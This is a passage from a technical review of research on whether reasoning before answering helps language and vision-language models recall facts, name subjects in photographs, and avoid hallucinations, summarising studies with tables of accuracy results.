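With r at 10%, the ceiling is about 52%, and with r at one third, it is about 60%.

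Venhoff and colleagues tested three of the same four models, so their results give a rough estimate of r. When the name was given in text, step-by-step prompting corrected a net 2% to 9% of the failures in Gemma 3 12B and the text versions of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That would put the ceiling in the example at 49% to 51%.

Repeated attempts also help only up to a point. Gu and colleagues had models answer 100 questions of each type up to 100 times and scored the best answer to each. Accuracy rose over about the first 30 attempts and then levelled off, so bad luck on a single try does not explain many of the remaining failures. However, a different prompt might bring out facts that repeating the same one never would. Models trained to think might also recover more facts than models that are only prompted to think.

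## Does thinking first help a model name things and recall facts?

The estimate that thinking would recover only 2% to 9% of the unknown facts came from models that think only when prompted to. Text models trained to think do much better, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that thinking can do little about factual errors.

### Stored facts that models can't recall directly

Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten tasks about each. Two are the encoding tasks described earlier, four are the questions that test whether a model knows the fact, and four are multiple-choice versions of those questions. They ran 13 text models on every task eight times, with thinking and again without.

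They always measured encoding without thinking. A model that thinks could work out where Oasis played their first gig from other things it knows about Manchester, and a right answer would then not show that it had stored this fact. Each fact ends up in one of these groups:

| | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
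| Not encoded | Under 0.5% of cases, left out | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |

The leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking and 11% or 12% with it. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors and a larger share in stronger models, so missing facts caused only a minority of errors on this test.

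In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't know directly, and only 5% to 20% of those it hadn't encoded. We would expect this difference if thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has stored. Inference could also explain part of it, since a model that never learned one fact about a band has probably missed related facts. But each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of steps, so Calderon and colleagues consider recall the simpler explanation.

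Thinking helped most with the facts that models had the most trouble recalling. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the articles, not far below the 99.5% for the most-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the least-read articles and 85% of those from the most-read ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 points for the least-read articles and 11 points for the most-read.

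Questions that reverse the order of the source text, such as asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club, were also harder to answer without thinking first. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when the question was reversed and 83% when it kept the original order. Thinking cut this gap to two points. Reversed questions were no harder than the others when they were multiple-choice. The models could recognise an answer that they couldn't produce, much as vision-language models can agree with a suggested name more easily than they can supply one.

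A model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions, which makes recall look worse than it would in ordinary use. Among the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that didn't pass failed only on the reversed questions. Someone asking GPT-5 a plain question in the usual direction would therefore see recall failures at a lower rate than "a quarter to a third".

Training a model to think also seems to matter. In the models trained this way, thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight attempts. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 have no such training, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, this raised the chance that at least one of the eight answers was right but lowered the chance that nearly all were. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The model families also differ in size and data, so the comparison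 can't prove that the training is responsible. But it suggests that the results from prompted vision-language models in earlier sections understate what thinking can recover.

None of this breaks the limit set by the data processing inequality, because the recovered facts were in the weights.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Thinking first can help a text model answer even simple factual questions, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", though the reason is less obvious than for a sum with several steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three text models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the weights are the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions for which at least one answer was right. Thinking raised this count for all three models on both question sets,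 and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more than simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

The researchers then tested two explanations in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that thinking gives the model more computation, since each extra token before the answer adds a fixed amount of processing, whatever the token is. To separate this effect from the content of the thinking, they replaced the thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

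The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler EntityQuestions. The repeated sentence contains no information relevant to the questions, so the gain must come from better use of what the model already knew. Writing the sentence only once worked less well, so being in thinking mode can't account for the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

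Meaningless filler text never fully matched real thinking. The second explanation is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts stated in the model's thinking and deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts along with the question. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, it did as well as with full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

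In one example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from that list, leaving out the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

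In a separate analysis, the same model averaged 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the two sets with ordinary thinking. If those figures are comparable with the ones above, filler accounted for at least three-quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The content of the thinking would then matter most for hard facts that the model recalls only once in many attempts.

#### When the recalled facts are false

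Priming depends on facts the model generates itself, and some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of the samples with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples of thinking about the same question. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. This still doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because thinking about the wrong person from the start could cause both errors. Keeping only the samples whose facts passed the check would raise accuracy to 31.3% and 59.8%. The check requires a search tool, so these figures show the potential gain from filtering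 rather than what the model could do alone.

When a model is shown a photograph, the first fact it recalls is usually the name of the subject. If it correctly names the Perito Moreno Glacier, it may then recall the national park and the nearest town, which should make "Argentina" easier to recall. If it mistakes the glacier for Grey Glacier, which is in Chile, the facts it recalls may all be true of Grey Glacier but will still lead it to the wrong country.

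### Right answers that thinking overturns

Thinking first can raise a model's average score while making some of its answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted the questions that the text model Qwen3, in five sizes, got right only with thinking and those it got right only without it. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version as shares of all questions. The first three tests use factual questions, and the last uses school mathematics problems.

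| Test | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer overturned | Net change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 11.7% | 7.5% | +4.2 |
| NQ-Open | 9.4% | 8.1% | +1.3 |
| PopQA | 7.1% | 4.6% | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.0% | 0.9% | +5.1 |

On TriviaQA, thinking corrected about a quarter of the model's wrong answers and made about one in seven of its right answers wrong. Across the five model sizes, the net change in accuracy on the factual tests ranged from zero, for the smallest model on PopQA, to +6.9 points, for the same model on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the three largest models lost nearly as many right answers as they gained.

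Both columns include some changes unrelated to thinking, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes change them anyway. These changes should be about equally common in each direction, so the net figure is more reliable. Calderon and colleagues also note that some facts become unknown when thinking is on.

In one overturned answer, the model had correctly said without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". The thinking behind overturned answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The model can check a doubt about a mathematics problem against the numbers in the question, but there is nothing to check against in a question about who governs an island.

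Some of this harm is avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained two of the models by sampling six answers with thinking and two without for each question. They compared all eight answers, so training reinforced thinking less on questions where direct answers did better. Average accuracy on six factual tests rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the same questions with only thinking samples raised accuracy to 23.3% and 27.9%.

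#### Telling similar people apart

Naming a thing often means choosing between similar candidates. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a text version of this problem with 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The model is given both names and must choose one.

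| Model | Errors with less thinking | Errors with more thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The DeepSeek comparison is between its versions with and without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, which may explain its low error rates.

Many of the errors weren't due to missing facts. When Hu and colleagues asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, Claude answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases it had gotten wrong with less thinking. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong. Extra thinking probably helped Claude and DeepSeek because they wrote out the relevant facts and could then compare them. However, telling two moths apart in a photograph may depend on a mark on the wing, and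 recalling facts about moths won't help unless the model also detects the mark.

### With photographs, naming is the harder step

Min and colleagues tested four vision-language models trained to think (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a collection of factual questions about people, places and things shown in photographs. In 76% of the errors, the model had the wrong subject in its thinking. When the researchers replaced the photograph with the subject's name, the models answered 85% of those questions correctly.

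Multiplying the two figures suggests that supplying the name would fix about 65% of the errors. In the other 35%, the model either identified the subject correctly but gave the wrong fact, or still answered wrongly when given the name. By contrast, unknown facts were the most common failure in the decision tree study by Vo and colleagues. Thinking may partly explain this difference, along with the differences in test design already described. If thinking had already helped the newer models recall many of the facts, naming would be the main obstacle left.

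Min and colleagues conclude that most errors don't come from missing knowledge. That is true only if "knowledge" excludes the link between names and appearances, because a model that mistakes one building for another may never have learned what the correct one looks like.

Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered some factual questions about subjects it failed to name, which complicates the idea that naming limits everything else. When Min and colleagues tested it on the same 1,257 photographs, it got 41.6% of the names and 55.9% of the factual questions right. It therefore answered at least 14% of the factual questions correctly despite failing to name the subject when asked. The wording of a factual question may give the subject away, or the answer may be easy to guess.

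#### What successful thinking contains

Min and colleagues compared thinking that reached the right name with thinking that didn't. Both usually mentioned the same objects. In one example, a model saw an aerial photograph of a brick campus with a large white dome, reasoned that this suggested a university in the American Midwest, and answered "University of Northern Iowa". In another attempt, it recognised the dome as Syracuse University's Carrier Dome and answered correctly. The researchers call a distinctive feature that brings a name to mind, such as this dome, an entity-recall clue.

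To test whether clues make the difference, the researchers used questions that a model named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. In a failed attempt at each question, they found the point where the model first proposed a wrong name. Just before that point, they inserted either a clue or a general description of the picture, or added nothing, and then let the model continue.

| Inserted text | Before the wrong name | After the wrong name |
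| --- | --- | --- |
| Clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

The changes are relative to inserting nothing. They show that describing more of the picture does little to help a model name things, and that a good clue can lead a model to the right name even after it has proposed a wrong one.

These results don't show how much a model could gain by thinking harder on its own. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the clues after seeing the right answer, and the researchers kept only those from which another strong model, GPT-6 Luna, could name the subject without the picture. The inserted clues therefore added outside information about which detail matters and what it is. A model that can't tell the Carrier Dome from any other dome couldn't have written that clue. The results are also limited to subjects the models could already name some of the time.

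#### Training a model to look for clues

A fairer test is whether a model can learn to find clues for itself. Min and colleagues developed a training method called ClueRL for this purpose. It starts from ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here scores each of eight answers relative to the group:

A = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

ClueRL calculates a second score of the same kind for whether the thinking mentions a known clue. It adds this score only to the tokens that state the clue:

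A on clue tokens = A_answer + λ × (average response length ÷ clue length) × A_clue

The weight λ was 0.7 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and four mention a clue. A wrong answer then scores −0.58, and mentioning a clue scores +1. If responses average 1,000 tokens, the clue takes up 20, and λ is 0.7, the clue tokens get an extra 35. Even when the final answer is wrong, training then strongly encourages the model to write the clue, while discouraging the rest of the response. Removing the scaling or spreading the bonus over the whole response eliminated the benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning.

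They trained two Qwen3.5 models only on naming and excluded every test subject from the training data. The table gives average accuracy over three naming tests and three tests of facts about the thing pictured.

| Model and task | Before training | Rewarding right answers only | ClueRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, naming | 32.6% | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, facts | 43.7% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
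| Qwen3.5-9B, naming | 35.6% | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, facts | 50.3% | 51.0% | 51.9% |

The gains are real but small, about two points in total. More than half of the improvement in naming came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the bonus for clues added less than one point. The models had not trained on the test subjects, so new knowledge about them can't explain the gains. Part of the improvement was in reliability. Of 2,264 subjects, the larger model named 693 correctly in all eight attempts before training and 794 after.

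One success was identifying the Dead Sea. Before training, the larger model relied on the lake's outline and called it the Sea of Galilee. After ClueRL training, it detected the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end and named the lake correctly.

On WorldVQA, the larger model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 22.3%. The researchers could find a usable clue in only 30% of the test images. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 32.6% on those images and from 16.3% to 17.8% on the others. If the model had already learned most of these names but overlooked the clues, training it to look for them should have helped more. However, two rounds of training on a modest set of images may not have taught it to look very well, and even before training, its thinking mentioned a clue in 62% of the cases where one was available.

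These experiments compare one kind of thinking with another. To find out whether thinking helps with naming at all, researchers have to compare it with answering straight away.

### Species, car models and pet breeds

In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) asked five vision-language models to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, first telling them to give only the answer and then telling them to reason step by step. The table averages the results over the five models.

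| Subject | Answer only | With reasoning | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 31.3% | −5.3 |
| Flowers | 41.2% | 33.0% | −8.1 |
| Cars | 63.0% | 53.7% | −9.3 |
| Pets | 49.2% | 56.6% | +7.4 |
| Average | 47.5% | 43.7% | −3.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently lowers accuracy, but it raised accuracy on pets in all five models. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that people often describe dog and cat breeds by their ears, coat and build, so a written description may help a model recall the breed. Text about cars may contain less detail about what separates one model year from the next.

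They also trained Qwen2-VL-2B with reinforcement learning and rewarded it for keeping its reasoning within a set length. Accuracy fell as the required length grew. However, the longest setting was 60 to 80 characters, or roughly a dozen words, so this is weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens before naming a landmark. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by GPT-4o did worse than one fine-tuned on the answers alone, so badly written reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

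The five models in the main comparison are from 2024 and 2025, have at most eight billion parameters, and reasoned only because the prompt told them to. On text tasks, prompting helped such models less than training did. The study therefore shows that step-by-step prompting is a poor way to get small models to name things, but not how much a current thinking model would gain from reasoning about the same images.

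### Do the text results carry over to images?

The text results probably do apply to the second step, recalling a fact about something already named, because a name the model has written works much like one in the question. Two findings are consistent with this: Venhoff and colleagues measured gains from chain-of-thought, and Min and colleagues found that thinking models, once they had the name, answered most of the questions they had failed.

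The size of the effect would depend on how many of the facts a model has encoded. The Wikipedia study is a favourable case because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, from a source that developers use heavily in training. Encoding failures also fell with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 85% of the facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Many experiments with images use open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, which probably lack many more facts than GPT-5 does.

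The example in the previous section shows how much this matters. Perfect recall there raised accuracy to 48%, and the other 37 "unknown" facts added 37r, where r is the share that thinking recovers. Suppose a share e of those facts is in fact encoded. If thinking recovers half of the encoded ones and a tenth of the others, in line with the text results, then

r = 0.5e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.4e

| Share of "unknown" facts that are encoded | Recovered by thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
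| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | 55% |
| 50% | 30% | 59% |
| 90% | 46% | 65% |

Even in the most favourable row, the model gets about a third of the questions wrong. In 15 of those 35 errors, it can't name the subject.

The text results are a weaker guide to how well models name things in images. A model may have been trained on a whole article about a rare fish but very few photographs of it. It would then encode many facts about the fish without learning to connect its appearance to its name, and recalling those facts wouldn't supply the connection. High encoding rates for little-read Wikipedia articles therefore don't imply that models have learned what their subjects look like.

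No published study appears to have measured encoding for images as Calderon and colleagues did for text. Vo and colleagues come closest by distinguishing unknown from unrecallable facts, but they ask a single question with the name supplied, which tests recall. A closer counterpart would show a model a photograph with its original caption, cut off just before the name, and check whether the model can supply the name. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a blank image, because some captions give the name away. If models completed many captions for things they otherwise misname, thinking would have much more to recover than the two points ClueRL gained.

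## Does longer reasoning weaken attention to the image?

Thinking led the text model Qwen3 to replace a correct answer about Christmas Island with a wrong one. Vision-language models could also lose correct answers if they pay less attention to the image after writing a lot of text. For example, when asked how many people are standing on the Perito Moreno Glacier in a photograph, a model might correctly count five if it answers immediately, but say six after writing several paragraphs about tour groups and ice.

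Weaker attention to the image would be a different problem from missing knowledge, because the model that miscounts the people had all the information it needed and introduced the error while reasoning. Answering sooner or looking at the image again should fix the error.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, using five benchmarks that mainly test visual perception. All eight reasoning models hallucinated more than the models they were built on, at both three and seven billion parameters.

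That comparison can't show that long thinking did the damage, because the extra training may have changed the weights in ways that hurt vision even when a model answers briefly. So Liu and colleagues also varied the length of thinking within the same model. They did this by capping the number of thinking tokens, by adding the word "Wait" when the model stopped so that it carried on, and by steering its internal states. For the steering, they averaged the model's states over long chains of thought and over short ones, and took the difference *d* at each layer. They then adjusted the states as the model wrote:

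new state = old state + α × d

A positive α makes the thinking longer and a negative one makes it shorter.

Accuracy generally rose as the reasoning got longer, then fell. It peaked at a greater length on visual mathematics problems than on hallucination tests. The reasoning chains were short by current standards, at no more than 300 tokens on the hallucination tests. The models were also less accurate with an empty thinking section than with a little thinking.

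The steering may have changed more than the length of the reasoning. Long chains tend to come from harder questions, so *d* could also reflect other differences in the model's state on hard questions. All the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and Liu and colleagues describe their conclusions about training as observational.

### Stopping a model partway through

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner test, interrupting three reasoning models at a comma, full stop or line break in their thinking and telling them to answer immediately. The reasoning up to the earlier of two stopping points is the same in both cases, so the change in accuracy between them measures the effect of the text in between.

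Early thinking raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, but the gains later levelled off and in some cases reversed. On MMStar and HallusionBench, the two benchmarks that depend most on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, a drop that cancelled nearly all the benefit of thinking.

Tian and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort one model's wrong answers, those of Vision-R1, by cause. GPT-5 attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic, leaving about 12% for all other causes, including missing or false knowledge. Knowledge errors are probably rare here because the benchmarks are mostly diagrams, puzzles and questions about visible details.

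By one estimate, stopping earlier could recover 32% of perception errors. That estimate is generous because it counts every error where the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point, and with many attempts some will be right by luck. In a stricter check, stopping at one fixed point recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors, and trying four fixed points recovered 15.4%. All these figures leave out the right answers that stopping early would make wrong, so the drop of about two points from the peak is a better guide to the net harm.

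### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues call their explanation "visual forgetting," meaning that the model relies more on its own text and less on the image as its thinking gets longer. To test this, they inserted either a smaller copy of the image or a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at four points in the thinking. Both changes sharply raised attention to the image. For one of the models, VLAA-Thinker, average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 53.2% with the repeated image and to 52.3% with the sentence.

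The repeated image may help for another reason. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the image usually comes before the question. A second copy lets the model use the question when it processes the image, which could improve its answer even if its attention to the image had not weakened.

Stronger evidence comes from testing a model on the image partway through its reasoning. Tian and colleagues interrupted Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different points in its thinking and asked it to judge simple statements about the image, such as "the rear of the bus displays the number 1853". Half the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model's accuracy fell as the thinking went on and approached that level. The model had not been trained on such interruptions, which may have lowered its accuracy, but that alone wouldn't explain why later interruptions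 lowered it more.

They then built the test into reinforcement learning, in a method called VAPO. Each sampled chain of thought receives 20 such statements at random points, and the reward is

reward = correct answer + correct format + 0.1 × score on the statements

The last term counts only if the final answer is right, because otherwise a model could earn it by writing almost no reasoning. Statements near the end of the chain carry up to about 4.5 times as much weight as those at the start.

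After this training, the model judged about 90% of the statements correctly throughout its thinking. It averaged 55.9% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. Its reasoning chains averaged 284 tokens, about as long as Vision-R1's 291. Long reasoning is therefore compatible with accurate perception, at least at these lengths.

### Attention is not proof of use

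Much of the evidence for visual forgetting comes from measurements of attention. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models gave less attention to image tokens than the models they were trained from, and that steering them towards longer reasoning chains reduced this attention further. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found the same difference between reasoning models and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 photographs. Tian and colleagues use one randomly chosen mathematics problem to illustrate how attention to the image declines over the course of a chain.

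Some of this decline is automatic. When a model writes a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a positive weight and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. If I is the total weight on the image and T the total weight on text, then

image's share = I ÷ (I + T)

Suppose I is 20 and T, the combined weight of 100 text tokens, is 80, so the image gets 20% of the attention. If the model writes 300 more tokens with the same average weight, T rises to 320 and the image's share falls to about 6%. The model still weighs each part of the image against each word as before. The extra text could drown out visual details, but a falling share doesn't show that it has.

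Low attention to the image at the end of a reasoning chain can also be harmless. Ma and colleagues found that R1-Onevision-7B gave the image less than 4% of its attention while writing its final answer and gave most of the rest to its thinking. If the model has already written in its thinking that the traffic light is red, it can base its answer on that text.

Tian and colleagues tested the importance of attention directly by rewarding a model for it. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

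| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 51.6% |
| Added reward for attention to the image | 51.8% |
| Added reward for judging statements about the image | 56.0% |

Rewarding correct perception helped more than rewarding attention, which had little effect. Where attention goes may matter more than how much there is. In the work on unused visual evidence described earlier, Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors by increasing attention to the particular object in the question.

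### How a mistake spreads through a chain

A false detail in the thinking can affect everything the model writes after it. Ma and colleagues had R1-Onevision-7B describe photographs in detail, measured hallucination separately in the thinking and the answer, and found a correlation above 0.96 between the two rates. Fang and colleagues found that most answers contained a hallucination when the thinking did, but almost none did when the thinking was free of hallucinations.

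Both results fit the idea that errors spread from the thinking to the answer, but they don't establish it, because a cluttered or blurred photograph could cause mistakes in each independently. To rule this out, researchers have to change the thinking while keeping the image the same.

Ma and colleagues also looked at where in the reasoning chain errors arise. GPT-5 and three human annotators labelled each passage as normal or "divergent", meaning that the model was following associations instead of describing what it saw. Divergent passages had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising given the labels, since a passage that strays from the image is more likely to mention things that aren't in it.

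Their attempt to fix the problem is more informative. They calculated a score E for each possible next word, which is high when the image tokens leave the model uncertain about that word. When the score passed a threshold, they multiplied the word's probability by e^(−αE), making poorly supported words less likely. With this change, the model GRIT-3B mentioned an absent object in 16.0% of its descriptions, down from 23.8%, and its accuracy on the hardest version of POPE rose from 77.5% to 79.8%.

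#### When a false description helps

In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the image and question fixed and changed only the caption supplied with them. They sampled several captions of each image with the same prompt, then used a group of automatic detectors to sort them into faithful and hallucinated captions. A model then answered the question with one kind of caption or the other. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

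| Task | With a faithful caption | With a hallucinated caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Robot grasping | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| Skin lesions | 63.9% | 75.6% |
| Plant diseases | 62.7% | 77.4% |

Across four models and four tasks, the hallucinated caption gave the higher score in 14 of 16 comparisons. We would expect the opposite if false details always damaged the answer.

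One likely reason is that HIVE treats speculation as hallucination. In one example, the faithful caption of a skin lesion mentioned its asymmetry and irregular border, and the model wrongly classified the lesion as malignant. The other caption added a detail about blood vessels that the image didn't properly support. That detail suggested a harmless growth, and the model correctly classified the lesion as benign. An unsupported guess about a disease can be a useful hint, and some of the guesses may have been true. The detectors also matched human labels on only 84% of a sample of 180 captions.

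The effect of a false detail probably depends on the question. If a model wrongly writes that there is a bench in the picture, it will get "Is there a bench?" wrong, but the error may do no harm when someone asks about a leaf disease. He and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest with moderately hallucinated captions and fell with more extreme ones. They compared two kinds of caption, so their results don't show that a hallucinated caption is better than none. They also used older models and supplied the captions as input, so the hallucinations didn't arise in the models' own reasoning.

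### Long answers and hard questions

Models hallucinate more in long answers even when they don't reason first. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues studied how three older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, described 500 photographs. Invented objects tended to appear towards the end of a description.

Length alone didn't explain this. The invented objects appeared earlier when Zheng and colleagues cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, and also when they put two sentences about the picture in the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases the model had fewer real objects left to mention. They conclude that models invent objects when they need to keep a description going without repeating themselves. The same objects also tended to recur when the prompt was reworded, so the errors weren't just random.

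A chain of thought may go wrong in the same way. Once a model has described everything it can see in an image, it can continue only by repeating itself, drawing conclusions or adding details it hasn't seen. The first two need not do harm, so the number of tokens would matter less than what the model tries to add.

Question difficulty also complicates the comparison, because harder questions lead to both longer chains and more wrong answers. In their VAPO results, Tian and colleagues split the benchmark questions by whether their final model wrote fewer or more than 300 tokens. With one statement per chain in training, accuracy was 53.7% on the short group and 47.3% on the long group. With 20 statements, it was 58.5% and 51.8%. If forgetting the image had caused most of the gap, training with 20 statements should have narrowed it. The gap stayed at six to seven points, which suggests that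 it arose mostly because the questions in the long group were harder.

Liu and colleagues' figures for six seven-billion-parameter models have a similar problem. The two models that wrote the longest reasoning on perception questions were also the least accurate. But both had first been trained to imitate written reasoning, while the other four were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Either the longer reasoning or the different training could explain the lower accuracy.

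### Tests where thinking helps

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) tested thinking on mainly visual questions. On the first level, a model chooses which of four patches or scenes completes a partly hidden photograph. On the second, it fills a gap in a grid of nine pictures that follow one rule, for instance about colour. The third level combines several rules. Guessing would score 25%.

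| Model | Level 1, off → on | Level 2, off → on | Level 3, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-VL | 23.9% → 29.2% | 26.7% → 39.2% | 25.2% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2% → 28.2% | 24.1% → 37.2% | 23.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6% → 31.2% | 28.3% → 46.8% | 24.0% → 31.4% |

Thinking helped in eight of the nine cases and made no real difference in the other. The first level is the most relevant here because it requires almost no reasoning beyond comparing images. Thinking raised scores on that level by five to eight points, but they remained close to chance. With thinking turned off, these models were guessing, so they had few right answers for thinking to overturn.

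Results from October 2026 on objects built from coloured blocks are more mixed. When allowed up to 1,024 thinking tokens, twelve open models improved by about 14 points on average at counting the distinct colours in an object and at judging whether it would fit in a container, but they got worse at counting all the blocks. Their accuracy at reporting the exact number of blocks of each colour remained very low, at about 1% with thinking. Working out hidden blocks from two views is harder to do in words than listing colours. When a model misread the object at the start, it often carried the mistake through the rest of its thinking.

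### Answers that never arrive

A token limit can make thinking look harmful when the model hasn't misread anything. If the limit cuts off a chain before the answer, graders usually mark the question wrong. The reported score is then

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) shows how much missing answers can affect measured accuracy. On 1,000 of the hardest POPE questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B got 87.4% right and the thinking version got 71.0%. But the thinking version gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 22.1% of the questions, and these counted as wrong. It got 91.1% of the rest right. To match the ordinary version overall, it would have needed to get about 74% of the unanswered questions right. Those questions were probably harder than average, so the thinking version may not have been the better of the two.

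Most of these POPE chains ended without a verdict after fairly little text, so the token limit may not have been the cause. The limit clearly was the cause for many questions on HallusionBench. The thinking version left 231 of 951 questions unresolved with a limit of 512 tokens, and doubling the limit resolved 112 of them. A low limit cuts off the longest chains, which tend to belong to the hardest questions, so it can create a false link between long thinking and failure.

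Token limits don't explain every loss in accuracy. In the block-counting test, two of the larger models averaged 37.4% without thinking and 19.8% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking. Doubling the limit from 2,048 changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it should have restored some of the loss if unfinished answers were the cause. The prompts with thinking also told the models to break the task into steps, so the length of the thinking wasn't the only thing that changed.

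### Chain length as a warning sign

Long thinking can help predict an error even if it doesn't cause it. Singal tried to separate wrong "yes" answers from right ones in the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. Each signal's score is the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens.

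| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the thinking | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average uncertainty during the thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Uncertainty in the final answer | 0.49 | 0.66 |

On HallusionBench, the thinking before a wrong "yes" averaged 323 tokens, compared with 176 before a right one. The POPE figures come from only 34 wrong answers. Singal also reports a score of 0.79 for uncertainty during thinking when the two benchmarks are combined. That is higher than on either alone, probably because HallusionBench produces both more uncertain thinking and more errors. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty can therefore make a signal look better than it is at spotting errors among similar questions.

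In the ordinary version of the model, uncertainty in the final answer scored 0.90 on POPE. Thinking seems to have removed most of that information, because the model's earlier text has already settled the answer by the time it writes "yes". This doesn't happen in every model, since uncertainty in the answer still scored 0.72 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

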